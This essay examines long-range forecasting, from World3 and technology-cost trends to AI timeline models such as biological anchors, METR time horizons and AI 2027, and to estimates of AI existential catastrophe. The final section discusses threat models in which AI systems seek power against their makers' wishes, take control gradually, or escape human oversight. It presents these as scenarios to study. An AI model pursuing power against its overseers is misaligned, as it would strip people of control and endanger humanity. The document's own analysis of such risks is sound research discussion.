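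The MIT group had reasons to doubt that progress could keep up. They cite a sugar factory where removing a pound of organic waste from the water costs less than $1 for the first 30% of the waste, but $60 once 95% is gone. Farmers raised world food production by 34% between 1951 and 1966, but they increased yearly spending on nitrate fertiliser by 146% and pesticide use by 300% to do it. These are good reasons to expect rising costs, but neither group could deduce the rate of progress over a century from them, so each assumed a rate.

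In his 1973 article "World Dynamics: measurements without data", the economist William Nordhaus complained that Forrester had neither estimated the relationships in his earlier model from data nor tested them. Bardi, who defends *The Limits to Growth*, thinks the criticism broadly covered World3 too. The MIT group's defence was that politicians already rely on models in their heads, built from the same incomplete information, and that written equations at least let others find the mistakes. The Sussex reruns support this defence, since critics could change one assumption and see what followed. But a model can be open to criticism and still be inaccurate. Hayes contrasts World3 with climate models, which rest on well-understood physics and decades of careful measurement, whereas economies have no laws of comparable power.

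### Fifty years of data

Several researchers have since compared World3 with what happened. Hayes reports that Graham Turner compared the model with data for 1970 to 2000 and found a close match. This was a fair test because the modellers could not have fitted their constants to those years. The University of Leeds course page *Limits To Growth* calls the scenarios "often very accurate".

But in 2000 the standard run was still 15 years from its peak, and a world with twice the resources would have looked much the same. If use grows by 4% a year from 1970, then by 2000 people have used 23% of a reserve that would have lasted 250 years at the 1970 rate, or 12% of one that would have lasted 500 years. In both cases, their yearly use in 2000 is 3.3 times what it was in 1970. Turner's match is therefore evidence that growth continued roughly as the model projected, but hardly any evidence that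 a collapse will follow.

Gaya Herrington published a later comparison in 2021, using the most recent version of the scenarios to see whether humanity was still following the path that led to collapse (Herrington, 2022). Two scenarios fitted the data best. One has twice the resources and ends in collapse, and the other has very rapid technical progress and ends in a milder decline. A scenario in which people deliberately stabilise the world fitted worse, so the comparison could rule that one out. But the two best-fitting scenarios had not yet separated enough to tell from the data whether the world was heading for collapse or the milder decline, which is the distinction that matters most.

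The dates in the standard run have proved wrong, since industrial output per person did not peak in 2015. The modellers had said that the exact timing was not meaningful, so the missed date does not refute the model, but this caveat also makes the model hard to test. In 2023 Nebel and colleagues adjusted the model's constants to fit recent data. According to the abstract that Resilience quotes, the adjusted model still overshoots and collapses, now "in the coming decade". This is weaker evidence than Turner's, because Nebel and colleagues chose the constants to match the data and kept the equations that produce the collapse.

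A model's fit to past data can overstate how well it forecasts. *Economic World Model* (2026) adjusted a simulated economy to match the years 2015 to 2019. This reduced the error by 45% in the simulations used for the adjustment, by 33% in new simulations of the same years, and by only 17% for 2020 to 2025. The remaining error for the later years was almost three times as large as in the new simulations of the earlier ones. The pandemic made the later years unusually hard to predict, but a forecast to 2100 is exposed to such surprises too.

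### Predicting what people will discover

The philosopher Karl Popper had already argued that, "for strictly logical reasons", nobody can predict the future course of history (1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, quoted in *Can we predict the future course of history*). He reasoned that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that nobody can predict by scientific methods how knowledge will grow.

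The second premise is convincing if it concerns the content of discoveries. An engineer in 1900 who could describe exactly how a transistor works would have invented the transistor. Popper was arguing against theories, such as Marxism, in which history must pass through predictable stages. He did not object to predicting what will happen under stated conditions, and the standard run is a prediction of this kind. But one of its conditions is that nothing important changes, which is almost certain to be false over a century.

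The second premise seems too broad, though, if it also covers the pace of progress. We can expect the solar panels of 2040 to be cheaper than today's without knowing their design. Popper's argument also doesn't rule out predicting probabilities. Astronomers can't calculate where Mercury will be in a billion years, but they can estimate the probability that the solar system will lose it. Perhaps modellers could do the same for civilisation by running a model many times with randomly chosen inventions.

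### Outcomes that nobody can list

To choose inventions at random, the modellers would need a list of possible inventions. Two dice have 36 possible results. The planets have infinitely many possible arrangements, but astronomers can describe every one by the planets' positions and speeds. But an economy can produce things that nobody has thought to list. Meadows and colleagues had this problem when they considered how people would behave during a collapse. They found new forms of social behaviour too difficult to imagine, so they left them out.

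Adding "something else" to the list of futures brings the total probability to 100%, but nobody can run the model from "something else", so h(x) has no value there. Suppose the listed futures have a total probability of 70%, including 20% for those that end in collapse. The true probability of collapse could then be anywhere from 20% to 50%. Even this range is uncertain, because the 30% for unlisted futures is a guess.

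Forecasters can avoid part of the problem by asking a question whose answers cover every case. Whatever people invent, world population in 2100 will either be above eight billion or it won't. But the answers list only the possible results, not the ways of reaching them. A forecaster can still give a probability from past trends or judgement, but cannot deduce it from a model that is missing some of the causes.

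### Forecasting the pace of progress

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress*, forecast technology without predicting any particular invention. They assume that the logarithm of a technology's cost changes by the same average amount every year, plus a random shock:

log(cost next year) = log(cost this year) + μ + shock

Here μ is the average yearly change, which is negative if costs fall. If the shocks in different years are independent, the typical error of a forecast is roughly

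K × √(τ + τ²/m)

where K is the typical size of a shock, τ the number of years ahead, and m the number of past years used to estimate μ. The first term under the root comes from future shocks, and the second from not knowing the trend exactly. The second term grows faster, so over long periods most of the error comes from a slightly wrong trend.

The table applies this to a hypothetical technology with μ = −0.10, K = 0.10 and 20 years of records. About two-thirds of outcomes should fall within the range.

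| Years ahead | Expected cost (today = 100) | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61 | 47 to 78 |
| 10 | 37 | 25 to 54 |
| 20 | 14 | 7 to 25 |
| 50 | 0.7 | 0.2 to 2.5 |

Farmer and Lafond tested their method, which also allows for correlated shocks, on records of 53 technologies. They made forecasts from past dates using only earlier data, then compared them with what happened. Once rescaled, the errors for different technologies and periods followed the same distribution, so a forecaster can state in advance how wrong a forecast is likely to be. No one has tested World3's errors in this way.

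Knowing more about the cause of progress adds little accuracy to forecasts. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress* (2017) compares this method with one that links falling costs to total production. The second was only slightly more accurate, and the two usually erred in the same direction by similar amounts.

These results are a good answer to Popper on the pace of progress in existing technologies. They would also have helped in the argument between MIT and Sussex, because a forecaster could use past records to estimate how fast a cleaning technology gets cheaper and how uncertain that estimate is. But the method is inductive, and its reference class is 53 technologies that somebody built and kept records of. Inventions that don't exist yet and new kinds of pollution have no cost records.

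A forecast of a technology's cost also doesn't show how much people will use it. The Limits to Growth repeated a 1971 Scientific American forecast that American nuclear capacity would grow from 11 gigawatts in 1970 to more than 900 in 2000. Capacity reached only about 100 gigawatts, although engineers already knew how to build the reactors. Utilities cancelled many orders as building costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than they had expected, and the Three Mile Island accident increased public opposition.

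## Models of when AI will do the work of researchers

Farmer and Lafond forecast a technology's cost from its past costs. Nobody can do this for an AI that replaces human researchers, because no such AI exists yet. Several groups have instead calculated when one will arrive from quantities they can estimate today, such as the computing power of the brain or the length of the tasks that AI systems can finish. The date can be deduced from the numbers entered, but some of those numbers are judgements, and changing them has moved the date by years. Estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe often depend on this date.

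### Biological anchors

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimates when companies will be able to afford to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Ajeya Cotra, who then worked for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used three inputs: the computation training would take with 2020 methods, the rate at which better methods would reduce it, and the computation companies could buy each year. In her model, transformative AI becomes possible once companies can buy enough computation to train it.

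Nobody had trained such an AI, so Cotra took the first input from biology. She estimated that the brain does about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second (a FLOP is one addition or multiplication). A person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to become fully productive, and by then the brain has done 10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ FLOP. For comparison, GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. Cotra doubted that machines would learn as efficiently as children, so she put the median for this "lifetime anchor" at 10²⁷ FLOP.

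The three anchors she trusted most start from a network that does ten times as much computation per second as the brain. The training cost is then

training FLOP = FLOP per second × seconds per trial × number of trials

The number of trials depends on the size of the network. A trial lasts until the network gets feedback on how well it did. Feedback takes about a second if the network is predicting the next word of a text, but could take years if it is learning to run a research programme. Cotra called the length of a trial her biggest source of uncertainty.

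The table lists her six anchors. The last two columns give a rough calculation of when companies could afford each one. The calculation starts from GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP in 2020 and assumes steady growth in effective compute, which is the available computation multiplied by the gains from better methods.

| Anchor | Median FLOP | Affordable at 3.6-fold growth a year | At 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
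| Computation in one human lifetime | 10²⁷ | 2027 | 2024 |
| Brain-like network, trials of seconds or minutes | 10³¹ | 2034 | 2028 |
| Network with as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 2039 | 2030 |
| Brain-like network, trials of hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2041 | 2031 |
| Brain-like network, trials of months or years | 10³⁸ | 2047 | 2035 |
| Computation in all of evolution since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 2052 | 2037 |

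The highest anchor is a hundred trillion times the lowest. Because growth is exponential, covering that range takes 25 years at the slower rate and less than 14 at the faster one.

Cotra gave each anchor a weight, kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were too low, and expected growth in spending to slow. Her model gave a 46% chance that the computation would be affordable by 2050, and she chose 2050 as her median date. In 2022 she moved the median to 2040.

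Narayanan and Kapoor object in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that assumptions about the brain's computation are "far more tenuous" than those behind asteroid estimates. They are right, because astronomers have tested the law of gravity on thousands of orbits, but no tested law connects the computation in a brain to the computation needed to train a machine with the same abilities. Cotra chose her anchors and weights by subjective judgment, and the deductive part of her model only converts those choices into a date.

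### The input that failed

So far, though, the model's main error has been to underestimate how fast training methods would improve. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, compares the model's inputs with later figures from the research group Epoch AI. Cotra was nearly right about how much companies would spend and how fast computation would get cheaper. But she expected better methods to make training about 1.3 times as efficient each year, and the actual figure was about 3. Together with some smaller errors in the same direction, this made effective compute grow 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold she had forecast.

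Cotra's main source was a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 program had halved every 16 months, a gain of about 1.7 times a year. She chose a lower figure because researchers could work directly on improving results on a narrow test like this one, but not on improving a transformative AI that nobody had built. Later research found much faster gains on hard tasks than on easy ones like the 2012 program's. Cotra had written that she spent less time on this input than on any other.

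This was input uncertainty, and Cotra understated it by using a single value for the rate of progress instead of a range. Her model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely. Tom Davidson's successor to her model, which also includes AI speeding up AI research, gives a date of about 2030 with the corrected inputs.

On his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander takes this as a sign that the approach was sound, because 2030 is close to current forecasts, one of which he helped to write. The test is weak, since it only compares one forecast with others, and it doesn't show that the anchors were right. By the rough calculation above, companies passed the lifetime anchor around 2024 without producing a transformative AI, but the other five anchors are still possible.

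### From 16 hours to a work-year

Newer forecasts rely on tests of AI systems instead of biology. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and then gives the same tasks to AI. An AI's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time. (It measures ability and has nothing to do with how far ahead a forecast is informative.)

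Suppose that an AI has a time horizon of 16 hours, about the longest that METR could reliably measure in 2026, and that it could replace a researcher once its time horizon reached a work-year of 2,000 hours. The number of doublings needed is

log₂(2,000 / 16) = 7.0

The doubling time has been 89 days since 2024, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), but about 196 days over the whole record since 2019. The last column of the table uses the faster rate and assumes that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

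| Required time horizon | 89 days per doubling | 196 days per doubling | 89 days, then 10% less each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work-year | 1.7 years | 3.7 years | 1.3 years |
| Three work-years | 2.1 years | 4.6 years | 1.4 years |

Requiring three work-years instead of one delays the forecast date by about five months at the faster constant rate and ten at the slower one. The choice of rate changes the date more than the choice of threshold does. The doubling time is an inductive estimate that depends on the test. When METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which moves the date for the one-work-year threshold more than four months earlier.

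The required time horizon is a matter of judgement. Nobody knows whether an AI that completes half of all year-long software tasks could run a research project, or whether a much less capable one would be enough.

### The curve in AI 2027

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) made the best-known forecast of this kind in *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI automates its own development and becomes far more capable than people. They later explained that 2027 was their most likely year when they published it, and that their median dates were somewhat later. The story was based on a Monte Carlo simulation of when a company would have a superhuman coder, an AI that does any programming task as well as the company's best engineer, but much faster and more cheaply.

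The simpler version of the model extends METR's trend, using the time horizon at which an AI succeeds 80% of the time. This horizon starts at 15 minutes in 2025 and doubles after 4.5 months. For the time horizon that a superhuman coder needs, two of the forecasters, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, chose ten years and a month and a half, respectively. In a little under half of the simulations, each doubling took 10% less time than the previous one. In the model, progress then speeds up further because better AI helps with research.

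A computational physicist who writes as titotal attacked the shape of this curve in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes 10% less, then n doublings take

T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

As n grows, this approaches T/0.1 but never exceeds it. With T at 4.5 months, the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. The table shows how long each curve takes, excluding any speed-up from AI research. The second row starts from an absurdly short 15 nanoseconds, a change a Reddit user had tried in the full simulation.

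| Starting time horizon | To 1.5 months, constant doubling time | To 1.5 months, shrinking doubling time | To 10 years, constant | To 10 years, shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 3.7 years | 2.4 years | 6.1 years | 3.1 years |
| 15 nanoseconds | 17 years | 3.7 years | 20 years | 3.7 years |

If the doubling time shrinks, an AI that can do almost nothing becomes a superhuman coder in under four years in the model. The date depends largely on the 10% shrinkage, but the forecasters had given no good reason for that value and used it in every simulation with this curve.

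METR's 11 data points were too few to determine the shape of the growth in time horizons. titotal fitted two curves to them, each growing faster than an exponential and having three adjustable constants. The curves matched the data about equally well, but by 2030 one reached an infinite time horizon and the other a few months.

The more complex version of the model, which the forecasters preferred, had a different problem. Its first step was to estimate when AI would match the best human score on a test of research engineering. The write-up included a curve fitted to past scores, but the program never used it. Each forecaster entered a range of dates by hand. Lifland told titotal that the curve had "informed" these ranges, though they differed a lot from the curve's result.

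### The forecasters' reply

Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleagues paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes and replied in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. Those corrections, together with others from another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few from the team, moved Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of one by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

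They agreed that many curves fit the data but defended the faster-than-exponential one, and now think they should have given it more weight. They argue that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which a horizon with a constant doubling time never reaches. They also think long tasks depend mostly on general skills such as planning and noticing mistakes, so extending the horizon from 1,000 to 2,000 years takes less new ability than extending it from one minute to two.

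titotal had already disputed the first argument. METR scores an AI on how often it succeeds, not on whether it beats a person, so an AI that fails more often as tasks get longer will always have a finite time horizon. Even if the time horizon does become infinite one day, this doesn't show that the doubling time is already shrinking at the lengths that matter for the forecast. The second argument is more plausible, but neither gives a reason for 10% rather than 5% or 20%.

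A fairer way to compare curves is to fit them to early data and see how well they predict later data. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) did this and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI ability. It attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. This supports faster growth than the old trend, but a new type of model could have raised the growth rate once without making it keep rising.

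The forecasters defend using such models by saying that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone". People deciding whether to go to law school, for example, already act on some guess about AI, and a written model lets others find its mistakes. The MIT group defended World3 in the same way, and titotal's corrections support the argument. But fixing the mistakes titotal found moved the median by about nine months, and all the fixes together moved it by more than two years.

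### New inputs in 2026

The forecasters, who call themselves the AI Futures Project, updated their dates three times in 2026. Their new target was the automated coder, a slightly less capable AI. A company has one when it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. They had shortened their estimates of the doubling time to 4 and 4.5 months. Kokotajlo also cut the required time horizon from three years to one because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him.

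By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wanted a better method, as they explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), because it was unclear which time horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite one would be enough. They preferred to start from uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. In the simplest version, uplift minus one doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo put the present uplift at 2, the doubling time at 5 months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which requires log₂(19/1), or 4.2, doublings and takes 21 months. The table varies only the present uplift.

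| Present uplift | Months until uplift reaches 20 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 44 | Spring 2030 |
| 1.2 | 33 | Spring 2029 |
| 2 | 21 | Spring 2028 |
| 4 | 13 | Autumn 2027 |

All four values have some support. In an early 2025 experiment by METR (2026), programmers took 19% longer when they used AI. In a later experiment, programmers from the first one took 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, which are uplifts of about 1.2 and 1.04. Both of these later results are compatible with no effect. METR thinks the uplifts are too low, because programmers who find AI most useful tend to avoid an experiment in which they might have to work without it. A survey at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gave an average uplift of 4 in April 2026, but programmers' own estimates are unreliable too.

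The AI Futures Project also tried a method based on AI companies' revenue. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods "independently" gave him nearly the same date, since he had only guessed the inputs and left the calculation to the computer. But he guessed the inputs to all three, and the group admits that it may have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views. The three asteroid-monitoring systems shared their data and physics, but different teams ran them.

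### The November report

On 5 November 2026 METR published a report on Anthropic, where four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks. They estimated that AI progress there was about twice as fast as in previous years, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration.

Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from this in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. All the forecasters now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development. By this they mean AI good enough that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without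 AI.

Lifland and colleagues kept the existing model and discarded every simulation that did not show a 1.7-fold speed-up in November. The median date in the remaining simulations was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Discarding simulations corrects the model's inputs but not its structure. If the model lacks some cause of the recent speed-up, the remaining simulations are those in which wrong inputs happen to compensate for the missing cause, and they may be wrong again after November. Lifland and colleagues have not settled on an explanation for why the model predicted the speed-up poorly.

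Outsiders cannot check the evidence either. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important data because it might help competitors. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but wrote that it is "hard to say exactly how much" AI speeds up the company's research. Cotra, now at METR, sees signs that would "naively" imply extreme superintelligence within a year, but has also called for much more and better evidence. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting.

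### 2027 or 2050?

Other experts expect a much later date. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports on a panel surveyed in April and May. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Assuming that happens, the median forecast for the date is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with an excellent forecasting record.

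| Forecast | What arrives | Median date | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | Affordable computation for transformative AI | 2050 | None stated |
| Cotra, 2022 | The same | 2040 | None stated |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Unclear on slowdowns |
| Lifland, April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2030 | Unclear on slowdowns |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | No deliberate slowdown |
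| Expert panel, spring 2026 | AGI | 2050 | AGI arrives before 2100 |

Different definitions explain only part of the gap. The panel's AGI has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, whereas an automated coder only has to replace programmers. But the AI Futures Project also forecasts an AI that equals or beats the best specialists in nearly every kind of mental work, which sounds at least as hard to achieve, and its members give that a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

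The forecasts depend on different conditions. An 80% chance of AGI before 2100, with half of that chance falling before 2050, is only about a 40% chance by 2050, so the experts' median would be even later without the condition that AGI arrives before 2100. The experts also had to allow for laws, accidents and pauses that might delay AI, which the AI Futures Project's November forecast excludes. Lifland and colleagues are calling for an industry-wide pause, and their forecast will no longer apply if one happens.

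### How the forecasts have done so far

Nobody has yet built the AI that these models describe, so only their intermediate predictions can be checked. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project judged that events were moving at about 70 to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. *AI 2027* correctly predicted that AI would automate much of programming in early 2026, but wrongly predicted that China would have consolidated its AI companies by the middle of that year. In November the same group estimated that the speed-up of AI research was five months ahead of the story. The August figure averages several measures, while the November one uses only one, which depends on METR's guess about how much of the acceleration is due to AI.

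Experts who expected slow progress have also made mistakes. The Forecasting Research Institute says recent results on standard tests suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. That is a reason to expect AGI before 2050, but it is hard to say how much earlier, because the tests consist of well-specified problems and researchers spend much of their time deciding which problems to work on.

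## The probability of an AI catastrophe this century

Even a perfect forecast of when powerful AI will arrive would not show how dangerous it is, because the danger also depends on whether people can control it and whether they could recover if they lost control. Nobody has a tested law or a record of past failures that would settle these questions. Researchers have still calculated a probability, mostly by splitting the catastrophe into stages and judging how likely each one is.

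### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known calculation is in the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022, first completed in 2021). It estimates the probability that AI systems seeking power against their makers' wishes will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning human extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Such an AI would have to plan, understand its situation and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which restates the argument, gives scientific research, engineering, military strategy and persuasion as examples.

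| Premise | Probability if all earlier premises are true | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such AI and can afford to | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 52% |
| AI that doesn't seek power in unwanted ways is much harder to build than AI that does but still looks attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some AI in use seeks power and does over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
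| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The multiplication is valid for any chain of events, because it follows from the definition of conditional probability:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B if A) × P(C if A and B)

Anyone who accepts Carlsmith's six percentages has to accept their product, 5%. Reactor engineers multiply probabilities in the same way, but they have records of how often real pumps and valves fail. Carlsmith had no such records for his premises, so his six percentages are subjective estimates.

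When he tried low and high probabilities for the premises, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%. The changes to each premise needn't be dramatic to produce this range. Multiplying six probabilities of 46% gives about 1%, and multiplying six of 86% gives about 40%.

Carlsmith later raised his estimate to over 10%. Earlier arrival dates for AI can explain only part of the increase, because even if the first premise were certain, the probabilities of the other five would multiply to 7.9%.

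### Routes that the chain leaves out

Carlsmith deliberately left out some catastrophes, including those in which AI gives too much power to the wrong people and those in which AI has harmful goals but doesn't seek power. His fourth premise also requires enormous visible damage. An AI that gained control gradually and lawfully, by running more and more of the economy, might not do a trillion dollars of damage until it was too late to stop it.

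Dung, a philosopher, argues in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe* that such a chain gives only a lower bound, because every forgotten route would add to the total. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne work from the opposite end. They ask how humanity could survive, and find four ways:

- Scientific obstacles prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
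- Extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying us.
- People reliably detect and disable any AI that wants to destroy us.

In this model, AI destroys humanity only if all four fail. If each has a 50% chance of failing given that the earlier ones have failed, the risk is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. If that chance is 10%, the risk is 0.01%, and if it is 90%, the risk is about 66%.

Dung objects that this method has the opposite weakness, because overlooking a way to survive makes the risk look too high. For example, many superhuman AIs with bad goals might keep one another in check, much as no person or group has ever been able to kill everyone else. So he treats the result as an upper bound and suggests using both methods to find a range.

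Cappelen and colleagues accept that their figure is an upper bound but doubt that it is far too high. They compare the task to estimating the chance that a friend will come to a party. Someone who considers illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter will have covered most of the reasons for staying away. This comparison makes their model seem more reliable than it is, because we know from experience why people miss parties, but nobody has seen a civilisation survive extremely powerful AI.

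The bounds also hold only if the judgements behind them are right. Carlsmith's later lower bound, over 10%, exceeds the upper bound of 6.25%. Dung says such a conflict would show that at least one of the estimates is flawed. The 6.25% is the more doubtful one here, because it simply assumes even odds at every step. The conflict is also worse than it looks, because Carlsmith's estimate runs only to 2070, while Cappelen and colleagues consider thousands of years.

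A fifth category for "other ways to survive" would have the same weakness as "something else" in a list of possible futures, because its probability would be a guess. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, shows how much that guess matters. If the new category also has a 50% chance of failing, the risk falls from 6.25% to 3.1%. If it contains four separate ways to survive, each with a 50% chance of failing, the risk falls to 0.39%.

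Leaving out a possibility can also distort decisions. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) points out that someone who lists too few possible states of the world will wrongly dismiss some actions because they seem worse than the alternatives in every state listed. For example, if the only danger on the list is AI that seeks power, rules against human misuse of AI seem to have drawbacks and no benefits.

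### Stages that look too unlikely

To judge Carlsmith's fifth premise, a forecaster has to imagine a world in which the first four are already true. People find this hard, and tend to judge each premise as if the world had not changed.

In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver split Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages. He gave Trump a 50% chance of surviving each, and so put his overall chance at 2%. Trump won the nomination, which doesn't by itself prove the estimate wrong, but a simple model shows how it could have been.

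Suppose that a candidate is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong candidate has a 90% chance of surviving each stage, and a weak one has a 10% chance. Before the race, every stage looks like a 50% chance. The chance of surviving all six stages is half of 0.9⁶, or 27%. Multiplying six 50% chances gives only 1 in 64, because it ignores that a candidate who survives the first stage is probably strong. Such a candidate has an 82% chance of surviving the second stage and, if they do, an 89% chance of surviving the third.

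AI may be similar. If an AI has done a trillion dollars of damage despite efforts to prevent it, it is probably more capable or harder to control than people had thought, which makes a complete loss of control more likely. But the same disaster would also alarm governments into acting. Carlsmith had to weigh both effects when he put the chance that such a disaster would lead to a complete loss of control at 40%, and nobody can check whether he got it right. As a partial test, he merged his six premises into three and again got an overall probability of about 5%. He admitted that this did little to rule out bias, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the six.

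People who worked with his premises found another difficulty. The third is that safe AI is much harder to build than unsafe AI, but careful companies might still manage to build it while reckless ones fail. To judge the later premises, a forecaster has to average over worlds where safe AI helps to defend us and worlds where it does not exist.

Grossi finds similar links among the four ways to survive. The best way to supervise a powerful AI may be to use another AI, which works only if someone has managed to give that AI acceptable goals. He supposes that half of the chance of successful oversight depends on this. Once alignment has failed, oversight then has a 75% chance of failing instead of 50%, and the total risk becomes

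0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 9.4%

This figure is one and a half times the previous one. Grossi gets it by treating possibilities he knows nothing about as equally likely, a principle he admits is controversial. When he splits oversight into three kinds instead of two, the result is 10.4%.

Splitting a catastrophe into stages still has an advantage, because a vivid story of disaster can seem likely even if it depends on several doubtful steps, and writing them down makes a forecaster consider each one. This only works if the forecaster judges the steps before the total. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) splits the risk into four probabilities, but describes its values as rough guesses loosely linked to experts' stories and to their private estimates of the total. Multiplying numbers chosen this way can't provide independent support for the total.

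### Averaging over uncertain guesses

Because Carlsmith's percentages are uncertain, Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, replaced each with a distribution of possible values and calculated the resulting distribution of the risk. Its geometric mean was 1.6%, much lower than Carlsmith's estimate. Bates concluded that the risk is more likely than not below 3%.

The objection is that a geometric mean answers the wrong question. Suppose there are two boxes of 1,000 balls. One contains 200 black balls and the other contains one. Someone picks a box by tossing a coin and draws a ball from it. The chance that the ball is black is the ordinary average of 20% and 0.1%, or about 10%. To take the geometric mean of the odds, we multiply the odds for the two boxes and take the square root:

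√(200/800 × 1/999) = 0.0158

which corresponds to a probability of 1.6%. Anyone who took bets at that price would soon be bankrupt. If black means catastrophe, the number that matters for a decision is 10%, even though there is a 50% chance that the box is nearly harmless. The Reactor Safety Study made a similar mistake when it took the geometric mean of two failure rates for its control rods.

Statisticians use geometric means of odds to combine the forecasts of several people who have seen the same evidence, which is a different task from finding the probability implied by one person's uncertainty. Bates could also be right that the risk is probably below 3%, because this is a claim about the median. If so, that would be a reason to find out which box we are holding.

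An interactive version of Carlsmith's calculation, built in the program Analytica, shows the same effect. Users can enter their own six percentages, see those of the experts who reviewed Carlsmith's report, and add uncertainty to all of them. With the reviewers' median percentages, the risk is 9.15%. With Carlsmith's own percentages, adding more uncertainty lowers the median risk from 5% to about 0.75% but hardly changes the mean.

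If we turn the question round and suppose that humanity must get six things right to survive, more uncertainty makes the median risk rise instead. Whether ignorance seems reassuring or alarming thus depends on how someone phrased the question. The mean does not have this problem as long as uncertainty about one stage is unrelated to uncertainty about the next. In general, for two uncertain probabilities x and y,

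mean of (x × y) = mean of x × mean of y + covariance of x and y

The covariance is positive if people who expect trouble at one stage also expect it at the next. The Analytica model omits this covariance. In the example of the strong and weak candidates, this kind of correlation accounts for the whole difference between 1 in 64 and 27%.

The model also allows for the chance that Carlsmith's whole argument is unsound. Users can combine its result with broader considerations, such as how often past predictions of doom came true, and choose how much weight to give each. Participants in a workshop on the model suggested equal weights, which seems prudent, but this choice is another judgement that affects the result.

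### Surveys and a tournament

Others have asked people directly for the total probability. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) cites a survey of 1,321 AI researchers in which the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a months-long tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters tried to persuade one another. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* gives the following estimates from the two groups of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100.

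| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

The two medians differ by a factor of eight, and few participants changed their minds, although the organisers paid them for persuading others. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' reasons and found that hardly anyone had used a quantitative model, particularly for what would happen after somebody built powerful AI.

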